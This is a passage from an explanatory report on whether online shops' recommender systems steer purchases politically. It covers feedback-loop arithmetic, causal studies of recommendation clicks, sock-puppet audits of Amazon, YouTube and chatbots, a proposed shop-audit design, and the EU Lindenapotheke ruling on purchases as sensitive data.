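| Jacket and juicer, or jacket and liberal memoir | 0 | 0 |
| Bin bags and any other product | 2 | 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.707 |

Shopper 5 buys the jacket and the bin bags. An item-to-item recommender can score each remaining product by adding up its similarities to the products she owns. The conservative memoir gets 1 + 0.707 = 1.707, while the juicer and the liberal memoir each get 0 + 0.707 = 0.707, so the shop suggests the conservative memoir. For someone who owns only the bin bags, the other four products tie at 0.707.

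The program has no political labels. It suggests the memoir because earlier buyers of the jacket also bought it, and it would do the same calculation for a tent and a sleeping bag.

Whether the suggestion changes what shopper 5 buys depends on what she would have done without it. She may already have been looking for the memoir, in which case the suggestion saves her a search. But if she would never have looked for it, the shop has led her from an ordinary product to a political one, and the purchase record looks the same either way.

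### How accepted suggestions feed back

Suppose shopper 5 buys the memoir and the shop recalculates its similarities. The table compares the result with what would have happened if she had ignored the suggestion.

| | Jacket and conservative memoir | Bin bags and conservative memoir | Bin bags and liberal memoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shopper 5 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| She buys the memoir | 1 | 0.775 | 0.632 |
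| She ignores the suggestion | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Her purchase breaks the tie between the two memoirs for people who own only bin bags, so they will now see the conservative one ahead of the liberal one. It also keeps the link between the jacket and the conservative memoir at full strength. If she had ignored the suggestion, she would have been the first jacket buyer without that memoir, and the similarity would have dropped to 0.816. The shop counts her purchase as further evidence that jacket buyers want the memoir, although its own suggestion may have caused the purchase.

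If the next shopper owns only bin bags and accepts the same memoir, that memoir's similarity to the bin bags rises to 0.816 and the liberal memoir's falls to 0.577. One purchase changes the numbers this much only because the table is tiny. But cosine similarity depends on proportions, so in a shop with 4,000 customers divided in the same way, 1,000 shoppers who acted like shopper 5 would change the numbers as much as she did.

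Similar behaviour on the other side is one of several things that could weaken this loop. If shopper 6 buys the juicer and the bin bags and then accepts the liberal memoir, every product's similarity to the bin bags returns to 0.707. That restores the tie, but the jacket and the juicer still have no buyers in common, so the two groups are as separate as before.

The recommendations also depend on the similarity measure. Amazon's compares a product's buyers with the average customer. Everyone in the example owns bin bags, so under this measure owning them would never favour either memoir, however many copies of each the shop sold, but a jacket buyer would still see the conservative memoir first.

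A shop could also leave out purchases that followed a click on a suggestion. In the example, the jacket's similarity to the memoir would then fall to 0.816, as if shopper 5 had ignored the suggestion. But the shop would also discard purchases people would have made anyway. It could instead show some shoppers randomly chosen products, which would give cleaner evidence about what people want but probably reduce sales. It could also weaken the political directions in the embeddings, as Faverjon and colleagues did, but this involves a trade-off between the political leaning, diversity and relevance of the suggestions.

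### Clicks that would have happened anyway

The loop matters only if recommendations cause purchases, and clicks don't reliably measure that. Someone buying winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to separate these "convenience" clicks from clicks that Amazon's recommendations had caused.

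They looked for days when one product suddenly attracted many more visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. If interest in the recommended products hasn't changed, any extra clicks on them must come from people seeing the recommendations. The rate of caused clicks, $\rho$, and the share of ordinary clicks that are caused, $\lambda$, are

$$\rho=\frac{\text{extra clicks on recommendations}}{\text{extra visits to the product}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\rho\times\text{visits before the surge}}{\text{clicks before the surge}}$$

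Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations each week. The author appears on television, which brings 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so $\rho$ is 0.03. At that rate, recommendations would cause only 3 of the usual 12 clicks, so $\lambda$ is 25 per cent.

The data came from 2.1 million Internet Explorer users who had agreed to share their browsing history between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses showed whether a visitor had clicked on an "also bought" link or arrived some other way. The team found 4,774 surges in which traffic to a product reached at least five times its usual daily level, and about 90 per cent of them passed the test for steady demand. The average $\rho$ was about 3 per cent, and $\lambda$ was about 25 per cent, so roughly three quarters of the clicks would have happened anyway.

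Recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30 per cent of the product page views in the logs. If recommendations caused a quarter of those views, they generated about 8 per cent of all product page views. Sharma and colleagues point out that this agrees with an earlier randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations increased page views per user by 5 to 9 per cent.

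They regard 25 per cent as an upper bound, partly because people would search harder if Amazon removed every recommendation at once. But they acknowledge that the steady-demand test favours products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. Ebooks were overrepresented among the surges. The logs couldn't identify purchases, so the study measures what people looked at rather than what they bought.

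The estimate also averages very different pairs of products. A reader who clicks from one conservative memoir to another might well have found the second one anyway. Someone shopping for a jacket is much less likely to have been looking for a memoir, so clicks from the jacket to the memoir are rarer, but the recommendation is more likely to have caused them. The filter effect concerns this second kind of click, for which 25 per cent could be far too low.

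### Do recommendations narrow what people buy?

If a recommender strengthens existing tastes, its users' choices should become more settled over time. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, looked for this effect on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. They compared "followers", who clicked something on at least 80 per cent of the recommendation pages they saw, with "ignorers", who did so on at most 20 per cent.

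For each person, the team averaged the embeddings of the first 100 items clicked between March and May 2019 and, separately, those of the last 100. They did the same with blocks of ten purchases. They then clustered each group by taste at the beginning and at the end, and measured how well the two clusterings agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

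| | Followers | Ignorers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Purchases | 0.065 | 0.064 |

Followers' clicks were slightly more settled than ignorers', but their purchases were not. Ge and colleagues suggest that income and prices limit what people buy, so a stronger interest may not lead to a purchase. A real difference might also be harder to detect in purchases, because ten purchases give a much noisier picture of someone's taste than 100 clicks.

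The study's other evidence is less convincing. A measure of how well the original clusters held together fell less for followers than for ignorers, but the team used more clusters for followers, and the size of the fall depends on the number of clusters. With 20 clusters for each group, the score for clicks fell more for followers (52.2) than for ignorers (50.7). The variety of items that Taobao recommended to followers shrank by only about 0.6 per cent. And because users chose how often to click, followers may already have had steadier interests.

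Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, found that recommendations made people's purchases more alike. They studied an iTunes plug-in that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. When people installed it, it uploaded the history of their music library, so the researchers could see which songs each person had added before receiving any suggestions. They counted every song added to a library as a purchase, wherever it came from.

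One study compared 858 people who joined a music recommendation service in March 2007 with 858 similar people who joined in May or later. From January–February to March–April, the share of pairs of new users who had bought music by at least one artist in common rose from 24 to 46 per cent. It stayed at about 20 per cent among those who hadn't joined yet.

Pairs of new users became more likely to have an artist in common partly because new users bought far more music. Their total rose from 97,226 songs to 173,088, while the comparison group's fell from 106,431 to 97,553. When the team randomly sampled the later purchases to match the earlier volume, the share of pairs of new users with an artist in common still rose from 24 to 35 per cent. A change in the mix of music therefore explained a little under half of the overall effect.

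The team also sorted listeners into five clusters by taste. With volume held equal, listeners in different clusters became more alike, while those in the same cluster did not become significantly more or less alike. If the clusters had been political groups, this would be the opposite of partisan sorting.

People chose when to install the plug-in, so a change in their taste could have led them to install it. Hosanagar and colleagues found no sign that tastes were already changing before March, and people from the comparison group changed in the same way when they joined later. A bigger problem is that about half of the users removed the plug-in and dropped out of the analysis. When the team assumed that these people had behaved like the comparison group, the overall increase in similarity remained, but the change in the mix was no longer statistically significant on the main measures.

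The plug-in also relied mostly on descriptions of the music and gave only 10 per cent of the weight to what other people chose. An "also bought" list has no such descriptions, so it might affect shoppers differently.

### An experiment in a shop

The strongest evidence on shopping comes from *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017), which reports a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned about a tenth of visitors to see a panel of products that other people had viewed together, and another tenth to see a panel of products that others had bought together. The remaining visitors saw neither panel.

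Both groups that saw recommendations bought about 5 per cent more items per visitor than the group that didn't. Their purchases were also more concentrated in the most popular types of product, especially when the recommender learned from purchases. Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products rose more.

Individual shoppers, however, did not clearly buy a narrower range. Lee and Hosanagar explain this by showing that recommendations led people to new kinds of products but led similar people to the same ones. The filter effect would likewise lead jacket buyers who had never bought a memoir to discover the same one. But the researchers did not measure shoppers' politics or the political leaning of products. Most visitors also came only once in the two weeks, so the experiment could show little about a feedback loop, even though the shop recalculated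 its similarities every three days.

A randomised experiment on Spotify, which Holtz reports in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, had the opposite result. Some users received podcast suggestions based on the music they listened to, while others received the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. The personalised suggestions made each person's listening less varied but increased the variety across all listeners. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Spotify experiment compared personalised suggestions with a list of popular podcasts, while the retailer's compared recommendations with no recommendations.

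The Spotify suggestions also appeared to change what people played in parts of the app outside the experiment. If shops' suggestions have similar indirect effects, leaving clicked recommendations out of the purchase counts would not fully stop the feedback loop.

### Newer studies of politics and purchases

The payment card study by Conway and Boxell measured both politics and spending, but it concerns companies' public stands on social issues rather than recommendations. For each stand, the researchers estimated what the company would have earned without it, using the company's past sales and those of thousands of other companies. On average, a stand that a quarter of consumers had heard about raised revenue by 3 per cent over the next month. Even among people who had made no relevant donations, those with a higher predicted chance of agreeing with the company responded more favourably.

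Shoppers can therefore sort themselves politically without recommendations, at least when they know a company's political stance. The card data don't record recommendations, so they can't show whether recommenders add to this sorting.

*Evaluating Amazon effects and the limited impact of COVID-19* (Berke, Calacci and colleagues, 2025) uses order histories donated by US Amazon customers. The number of different products people bought each month grew by more than 85 per cent on average between 2018 and 2022. This suggests that purchases didn't narrow, though people may have bought a wider range only because they bought more, since the number of days on which they placed orders grew by a similar proportion. The data also don't cover recommendations or customers' politics, so a customer who bought forty conservative books instead of ten would count as buying a wider range.

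Recent experiments that measure the political effects of recommendations involve videos and social media posts. For *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and varied how partisan its suggestions were. In four experiments with just under 9,000 people, more partisan suggestions did not detectably polarise attitudes in the short term.

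In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. This one-directional shift differs from the filter effect, which would lead buyers in each camp towards their own side's products. The experiment shows that a recommender can influence politics under some conditions, but X's feed has far more political content than a general shop's catalogue.

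None of these studies shows a shop's recommender steering purchases politically. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied a shop's recommendations and measured the political leaning of what people bought.

### Reflecting, amplifying or widening taste

Hosanagar and colleagues contrast two views of recommenders. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was concerned that recommendations encourage people to stick to their existing tastes, while Greg Linden, who helped to build Amazon's system, argued that personalisation helps people discover things. A third possibility is that recommendations mostly reflect what people would have chosen anyway.

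Most clicks from one political book to another on the same side probably come from readers who would have found the second book anyway. Sharma and colleagues found that about three quarters of "also bought" clicks would have happened without the recommendation, and the share may be higher for readers already looking for another book by a politician they like.

The evidence that recommendations amplify shoppers' existing preferences is weaker. A feedback loop follows mathematically if recommendations cause many purchases that would not have happened otherwise, but it can weaken if shoppers accept suggestions from both sides. On Taobao, only clicks showed much sign of amplification, and the study couldn't rule out that shoppers who followed recommendations had steadier tastes to begin with.

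There is better evidence that recommendations widen the range of ordinary things people buy, at least for music. But people can have more purchases in common and still divide more sharply over a few political products. If liberals and conservatives all bought the same new toaster while each group bought more memoirs by politicians on its own side, a study of all purchases could report that their buying had become more alike.

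A shop could test whether recommendations reflect, amplify or broaden customers' tastes by switching them off for a random group. Without recommendations, each political camp's purchases would stay equally partisan if recommendations had only been reflecting tastes, become less partisan if they had been amplifying them, and become more partisan if they had been broadening them.

Such an experiment would have to be very large. The group that saw purchase-based recommendations in the Canadian shop bought 5,170 items. If one in 480 were political, in line with the share of political links among Amazon's home products, that would be about 11 purchases. A 50 per cent increase would add five or six, which could easily happen by chance.

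Studying ordinary products with a political lean would be more practical. The graph neural network assigned a lean to 11.4 per cent of Amazon's unlabelled products. At that rate, the same shoppers would have bought about 590 of these products, enough to detect a change of roughly a tenth. But the result would depend on labels that nobody has checked against the politics of the products' buyers.

### What harm it could do

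A recommendation can expose a private trait even if it has no effect on purchases. Someone who shares an account or a screen with their family may not want conservative memoirs to appear after they order a jacket. The suggestions could reveal their politics, or give a false impression if they bought the jacket for birdwatching. To prevent this, a shop would need to change what it displays, whether or not anyone clicks on it.

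Narrower choice would harm people if they missed products they would have preferred. In the example, a shop with room for one suggestion would show shopper 5 the conservative memoir, though she might have liked the liberal one more. Similarly, if two brands of work boots are equally good but each sells mainly to one political camp, a shopper who sees only the brand her side usually buys may pay more than she needs to. She could still search for the other brand, so the harm would be greatest for people who rely heavily on suggestions.

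Recommendations would increase partisan sorting only if they moved many people's purchases towards what their own side buys. The consequences would depend on the product. A political book can change what a reader believes, though the YouTube-style experiments suggest that a little extra partisan material has limited effects in the short term. Boots contain no political argument, and a shopper may not know which side usually buys them. Purchases could therefore become more divided without anyone's opinions changing. People on opposite sides would then have fewer books, brands and hobbies in common. Hosanagar and colleagues consider such common interests valuable because they give people something to talk about.

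## Audits with test accounts and controlled inputs

Researchers outside a shop can open test accounts, known as sock puppets, give them different histories, and record what the shop recommends to each. Sock puppets reveal less than the embeddings that a shop's engineers can examine, and outsiders can't switch off recommendations for a random group of customers as the shop can. But researchers can control sock puppets far more closely than volunteers who donate their recommendations. If two accounts' histories differ by only one product, any consistent difference in their recommendations must come from that product.

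### Forty accounts on Amazon

The most detailed audit of this kind in an online store examined vaccine misinformation rather than politics. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) used bots to run 40 Amazon accounts for a week in August 2020.

Each automated account repeated one action every day, using a different popular book each time. Some accounts only searched for the book. Others also clicked on it, added it to the cart, or marked a positive review of it as helpful. The rest followed a contributor, such as an author, or looked the book up on Google. For each of these six actions, two accounts used books that promoted health misinformation, two used neutral books, and two used books that debunked misinformation.

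That makes 36 accounts. The other four built no history: two were controls, and two were twins that did exactly what the controls did. Amazon can give different results even to identical accounts, so a gap between a treated account and a control counts as personalisation only if it is bigger than the gap between a control and its twin. In Amazon's default search order, controls and their twins seldom matched, so Juneja and Mitra couldn't tell whether an account's history had any effect. In the other three orders they tested, search results were stable and history made no difference.

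To score the recommendations, they labelled each product 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it, and 0 if it was neutral, unclear or unrelated to health. Labelling a book meant checking its description, reviews and preview pages, and the author's other titles. Juneja labelled 3,367 of the 4,997 products herself, and each of the rest was labelled by three crowd workers. A majority agreed on the label for all but 34 of those.

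A page's score is the average label of the products on it. Homepages changed only for accounts that had clicked on books. For accounts that clicked on misinformative books, the score rose to 1 by the fourth day, meaning that every product the researchers examined on those homepages promoted misinformation. Scores for accounts that used neutral books stayed at 0 all week.

Accounts that added misinformative books to the cart saw less misinformation on their homepages than accounts that only clicked. Juneja and Mitra conclude that Amazon nudges people harder when they have shown interest but no intention to buy. But adding a product to the cart also triggers an extra homepage list, "Inspired by your shopping trends", which the accounts that only clicked didn't get. The products on that list may explain the difference by lowering the average.

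The homepage scores are based on little data. The researchers examined only the top two products in each list, and a homepage had at most three lists. In their statistical tests, they also treated the 42 daily homepages for each action as separate observations, although these came from six accounts whose histories were accumulating. The difference between the groups is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the tiny p-values overstate the evidence.

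The audit also provides limited evidence of personalisation, because links between products could explain most of the results. In a separate test without logging in, 12.95 per cent of recommendations on product pages promoted misinformation and about 2 per cent debunked it. The pages of misinformative products had the most misinformation. A homepage list headed "Related to items you've viewed" could repeat such links, filling the homepage with anti-vaccine books even if Amazon's software had learned nothing about the customer's attitude to vaccines.

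In another audit, *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), browsing misinformative items or adding them to a cart or wish list similarly changed the homepage but not the search results.

Neither audit shows the effect of a completed purchase. Juneja and Mitra decided that buying books and returning them would be unfair to sellers, so they used adding books to the cart as a proxy for buying them.

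### Political books and newer audits

In a 2021 briefing, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue criticised Amazon for using a system designed to sell more fitness equipment and gardening tools to recommend books with extreme views. According to Coda Story, the books' subjects included white nationalism and supposed fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Amazon replied that it had not designed its shopping tools to favour a point of view, the South China Morning Post reported in *Amazon.com algorithms push users towards extremist misinformation and conspiracy theories, study finds*. Both could be right, since co-purchases can link such books without anyone intending it.

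*Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems* (Bouchaud and Çetin, 2024) describes a much larger audit of two French bookshops. It covered the "also bought" suggestions that a visitor with no history would see for 48,636 books on Amazon.fr and 25,103 on Fnac.com. In both shops, these suggestions linked a large cluster of conspiracy-theory and politically skewed books, 1,776 titles at Amazon and 1,244 at Fnac. For example, the page for a book denying climate change led to anti-vaccine books.

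Leaving a cluster took an average of 24.9 clicks on recommendations at Amazon and 20.0 at Fnac, with a median of 11 at both. These numbers are hard to interpret because a cluster is a group of heavily interlinked books, which makes it slow to leave almost by definition. The averages also include clusters on subjects such as gardening, where slow exits are not a concern. The visitor had no history, so the audit tested links between books, much as the 2017 study of "also bought" lists did, and not whether the shops responded to a customer's politics.

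Audits from 2026 have mostly shifted to chatbots that give shopping advice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. The recommended products often changed between repeats. The team also sent ChatGPT the same questions through its developer access, moments after asking them on the consumer site. On average, only 12.0 per cent of the websites displayed as sources in either answer appeared in both. An auditor therefore has to repeat every request and record the answers shown on the consumer site. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), a related audit, found that telling a chatbot about the shopper changed the brands it recommended.

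*Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an audit in which journalists at The Markup found that Amazon promoted its own brands in search results. It fits several models to the scraped results. The models were about equally accurate, and being an Amazon brand was the most important factor in all of them, but the factors that ranked next differed from model to model. Scraped results can thus support several explanations equally well, which is a good reason to vary the inputs in an experiment.

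None of these audits gave accounts politically different shopping histories and compared what a shop then recommended.

### Bots that don't choose as people do

A bot that does nothing but click on one anti-vaccine book a day behaves like very few customers. Real customers also look at products such as nappies and phone chargers, so related recommendations would take up some of the homepage, and they ignore most of what a shop suggests. A scripted account can show how a recommender responds to an artificial history, but the recommender might respond differently to a real one.

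Morosini and colleagues tried to make their test accounts on X more lifelike by having a language model decide what to do with each post. They wrote 14 personas based on census and survey data and ran 80 accounts for each. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but could differ in one detail visible to X, namely age, gender or location. With the instructions $\pi$ held fixed, the effect of changing a detail from $s_0$ to $s_1$ is

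$$\Delta_\pi(s_1,s_0)=E[Y\mid s_1,\pi]-E[Y\mid s_0,\pi]$$

where $Y$ is some measure of the feed, such as the share of political posts. Averaged over all the personas, these effects were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Within single personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, and they went in different directions.

Using a language model to simulate shoppers might replace unrealistic scripted behavior with stereotyped behavior. Luca and colleagues found that language models associate some products with the wrong gender, and a model told to shop as a conservative might fill its cart with hunting gear.

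*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used bots that copied real people's viewing, taken from the browsing records of a panel of Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. The study selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. Of these histories, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 included varying amounts of far-right content. Histories with far-right content are rare, so the study deliberately included more of them than a random sample would.

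For each history, four accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the 60 videos that the person had really watched next. The other three followed recommendations, by taking the first video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The team calculated

$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{copying}}-y_{\text{following}}$$

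where each $y$ is the partisanship of the videos an account watched in the second half. If the copying account averages 0.10 and the following account 0.04, the gap of 0.06 is the part of the person's partisan viewing that recommendations alone would not have produced. A negative gap would mean that the recommendations were more partisan than the person.

The gap was positive on average for all three ways of following recommendations. It was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first half. For accounts that took the first sidebar video, each extra far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.003, so thirty would add about 0.09. The gap did not change during the second half.

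In a second experiment, accounts with far-right histories switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

The results probably overstate how much YouTube's recommendations moderate what the heaviest far-right viewers watch. The team grouped histories by all 120 videos, including the half that served as the comparison, so someone who lost interest in far-right videos halfway through was less likely to count as a heavy viewer. The people in the panel had also been using YouTube's recommendations all along, so the copied histories don't show what they would have watched without a recommender.

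An earlier audit seems to contradict these findings, because YouTube recommended politically different videos to accounts with different viewing histories. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions between very left and very right. The first suggestion on the homepage was a very right-wing video 65.5 per cent of the time for accounts trained on such videos, 24.1 per cent for centrist accounts and 6.6 per cent for very left-wing ones.

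But the accounts in the very right-wing group had watched only very right-wing videos, so 65.5 per cent was also a step towards the centre. Both audits' findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with different histories, and found that YouTube tailors its suggestions to a viewer's politics. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the suggestions with what the same viewer went on to choose, and found that following the suggestions blindly would lead to less partisan viewing.

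Researchers disagree about what happens when viewers keep following suggestions. In the 2023 audit, the share of very right-wing suggestions rose by about a third over 20 videos for accounts trained on such videos, but the average slant of the very right-wing videos they watched barely moved, from 0.77 to 0.79. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent audits found no extremist rabbit holes, but that researchers still dispute whether YouTube's suggestions favour one side.

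### Withholding an attribute, then disclosing it

Auditors who run the recommender themselves can control everything it receives. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models this way: GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all have newer successors. The study used 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had answered a survey about their age, politics and seven other traits. In each trial, a model saw 100 posts and recommended ten.

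In one condition the models saw only the text. In others they also saw details such as likes and follower counts, and in the last they saw all of that plus the author's survey answers. Each trial used the same posts in every condition.

Given only the posts' text, the models already favoured some groups of authors. The table gives each group's share of the posts they recommended minus its share of the posts they did not recommend, averaged over the three models.

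| Authors | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 or older | +3.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 |
| Left | +3.8 |
| Centre | −4.9 |
| Centre-right | −2.4 |
| Right | +2.6 |

The models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7 per cent of the posts by authors over 65 but only 15.3 per cent of those by authors under 25. A preference for a topic can therefore become a preference for an age group. Suppose a pool has 100 posts from older authors, 50 of them about news, and 100 from younger authors, 15 of them about news. A model that is three times as likely to pick any given news post as any given post on another topic will take about 61 per cent of its picks from older authors, even with no information about age.

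Adding likes and follower counts made most of the differences larger. Adding the survey answers on top changed little.

This design separates the effect of proxies from the effect of a stated age. In the text-only condition, the model isn't told the writer's age, so any difference must come through the writing. When the researchers disclose the age and leave the posts unchanged, any further change must come from the disclosure. Outsiders studying an ordinary recommender can't make this comparison because they rarely know which traits it receives.

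If a model had already inferred an author's age from the writing and was using it, stating the age would barely change the recommendations, so a small change would not rule out that the model uses age. Pagan and colleagues asked the models to guess authors' traits from single posts. Claude did little better than naming the most common group, and the other two models mostly refused. But the researchers acknowledge that a model may use information it can't or won't report. The typical association between a trait and being recommended shrank by only about a third after accounting for differences in topic, length, tone and similar features.

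Controlled inputs can also separate the effect of topic from that of political slant. Ghasemian and colleagues had language models reorder YouTube suggestions, and varied topic and partisan slant independently. The models gave more weight to topic for abortion and immigration, but more to slant for elections. A shop that suggests one conservative memoir to a reader of another might likewise be matching the genre, the slant, or both.

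### A design for auditing a shop

A test of whether a shop steers customers politically could combine parts of these designs. It would give several accounts the same realistic shopping history and then add one ordinary product, such as a water bottle, whose usual buyers differ in politics from account to account.

| Account | Added to the shared history | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bottle from a brand that conservatives favour | Treatment |
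| 2 | A bottle from a brand that liberals favour | Treatment |
| 3 | A bottle from a brand with no lean | Control |
| 4 | The same bottle as account 3 | Twin, to measure noise |

The shared histories could come from the order records that Amazon customers donated. Over two weeks, the bots would look up 30 products from one customer's record, click on them and add some to the cart. They would then do the same with the bottle. All four accounts would run at the same time from the same area.

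Choosing the products is the hardest part. The auditors could start with the labels from Ruch and colleagues, but they should survey recent buyers of several brands to confirm their politics. They should choose pairs with similar prices, uses and proportions of male buyers. They would need many pairs, perhaps 40 from different departments, because any one brand might have unusual links. They should also avoid obscure products, because clicks from a few test accounts could noticeably change the links they are trying to measure.

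The auditors would then record the first 200 recommendations to each account, leaving out bottles and anything else from the same brand. People who couldn't see which account a recommendation came from would label it conservative, liberal or neither, going by surveys of buyers where possible. With $C$ conservative and $L$ liberal products among $N$ recommendations, an account's score is

$$Y=\frac{C-L}{N}$$

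If account 1 gets 18 conservative and 8 liberal products, its score is 0.05. If account 2 gets 12 and 10, its score is 0.01, and the difference, $D$, is 0.04. Without steering, $D$ should average zero over many histories. The score differences between accounts 3 and 4 show how much scores vary by chance, and comparing accounts 1 and 2 with account 3 shows whether one side's products have more effect than the other's.

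The number of histories needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of $\delta$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $D$. If 11.4 per cent of products have a lean, as in the Amazon network, and each recommendation is independent, $\sigma$ is about 0.03. But recommendations come in batches (one fishing rod brings several more), so 0.1 is a safer guess until a pilot supplies a real figure. To detect a $\delta$ of 0.02, which is a net difference of four products in 200, the auditors would need 196 histories. Rounding up to 200 gives five histories for each pair of products and 800 accounts in all. That is 20 times as many as Juneja and Mitra used, but fewer than the 1,120 that Morosini and colleagues ran on X. If some pairs had much stronger effects than others,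 the audit would need more pairs as well.

The main outcome would have to be the political lean of ordinary products, because openly political products are again too rare. If openly political products were as scarce as political links among Amazon's home products, a test with 200 accounts on each side could reliably detect an increase in them only if it was about 45 per cent or more.

A few extra purchase histories should include a politician's memoir in place of the bottle. If even the memoir doesn't change the scores, something is wrong with the method, and a null result for bottles would not be evidence that they have no effect.

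To test whether recommendations lead customers to products they wouldn't have chosen themselves, the auditors could borrow the YouTube design and run two versions of each account. After buying the bottle, one version would continue with the real customer's later purchases, and the other would click on the first recommendation every day. If the second version ended up with more partisan products, the recommendations would be more partisan than the customer's own choices.

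Copying the disclosure test is harder because shops don't ask customers for their political party. Auditors could change the delivery address from a liberal town to a conservative one and keep the account's history the same, but the recommendations might then change because of differences in weather or local stock.

### What the audit would leave open

A finding of no difference would not rule out steering, because in a history of 31 products the bottle might supply only about 3 per cent of the information the recommender uses. The auditors could repeat the test with five and then ten politically aligned products, though each added product makes it harder to keep the histories alike in other ways.

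A clear difference might still reflect where a brand's buyers live rather than their politics. Adding pairs of products whose buyers differ in how rural they are but not in their politics would help, if such pairs exist. Even then, the auditors would need access to the shop's model to tell whether it had a political direction in its embeddings or just a table of products bought together.

Clicking on a product or adding it to a cart may not affect recommendations the way buying it does. For part of the sample, the auditors could buy cheap products and keep them, which avoids the problem with returns. But tests with bots can't establish whether a customer would buy what the shop recommends, or would have found it anyway.

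The shop might also treat the accounts differently if it detected that they were fake. Researchers often hide this for that reason, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). Some of the accounts' actions may also not register. When researchers repeated earlier audits of TikTok for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), following an account on the website seemed not to work, even for accounts that weren't bots. They also obtained the data that TikTok held on their accounts and found signs that its recommender had ignored some of their actions. Auditors of a shop should make the same check before concluding that a product had no effect on the recommendations.

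The TikTok replication took about nine person-months, and its results differed significantly from those of the original audits three years earlier. A shop can retrain or replace its recommender at any time, so auditors would have to repeat their tests regularly to know whether the results still held.

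## When European law treats a purchase as sensitive data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely determines whether a shop may suggest conservative products to people who shop like conservatives. Its strictest rules can apply before the shop has recommended anything.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" traits such as political opinions, ethnic origin or religious beliefs, or "concerning" a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list. Storing data counts as processing. A shop can usually process ordinary personal data on the grounds that it needs them to fulfil an order or has a legitimate business interest in them. Article 9 has no exception for either reason, so a shop will normally need the customer's explicit consent to process sensitive data.

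### A pharmacy on Amazon's marketplace

The leading case on purchases is C-21/23, known as Lindenapotheke after a German pharmacy that had sold medicines through Amazon's marketplace since 2017. German law lets only pharmacies sell these medicines, though many need no prescription. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and the details of the medicine they wanted. A rival pharmacist sued under German unfair-competition law to stop the sales until customers could consent in advance to the use of their health data. He won in two courts, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice whether these orders contained health data.

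The doubt arose because anyone can buy a non-prescription medicine for someone else. In April 2024 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the court, concluded that such orders were not health data, as LexisNexis' *CJEU Advocate General opinion* (2024) reports. He thought they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the customer's health.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), data concern health if someone could infer a person's state of health from them by combining facts or by deduction. An order for medicine allows this because it links a named person to the medicine, and the medicine to the conditions it treats. The order counts as the customer's health data even if the medicine is only probably for them. If it is for another identifiable person, the order may be health data about that person instead.

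The court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the seller meant to obtain it. A pharmacy that only wants to post a parcel is therefore processing health data. It can still do so if it clearly explains what it will do with the data and the customer then explicitly consents, or under an exception for providing healthcare.

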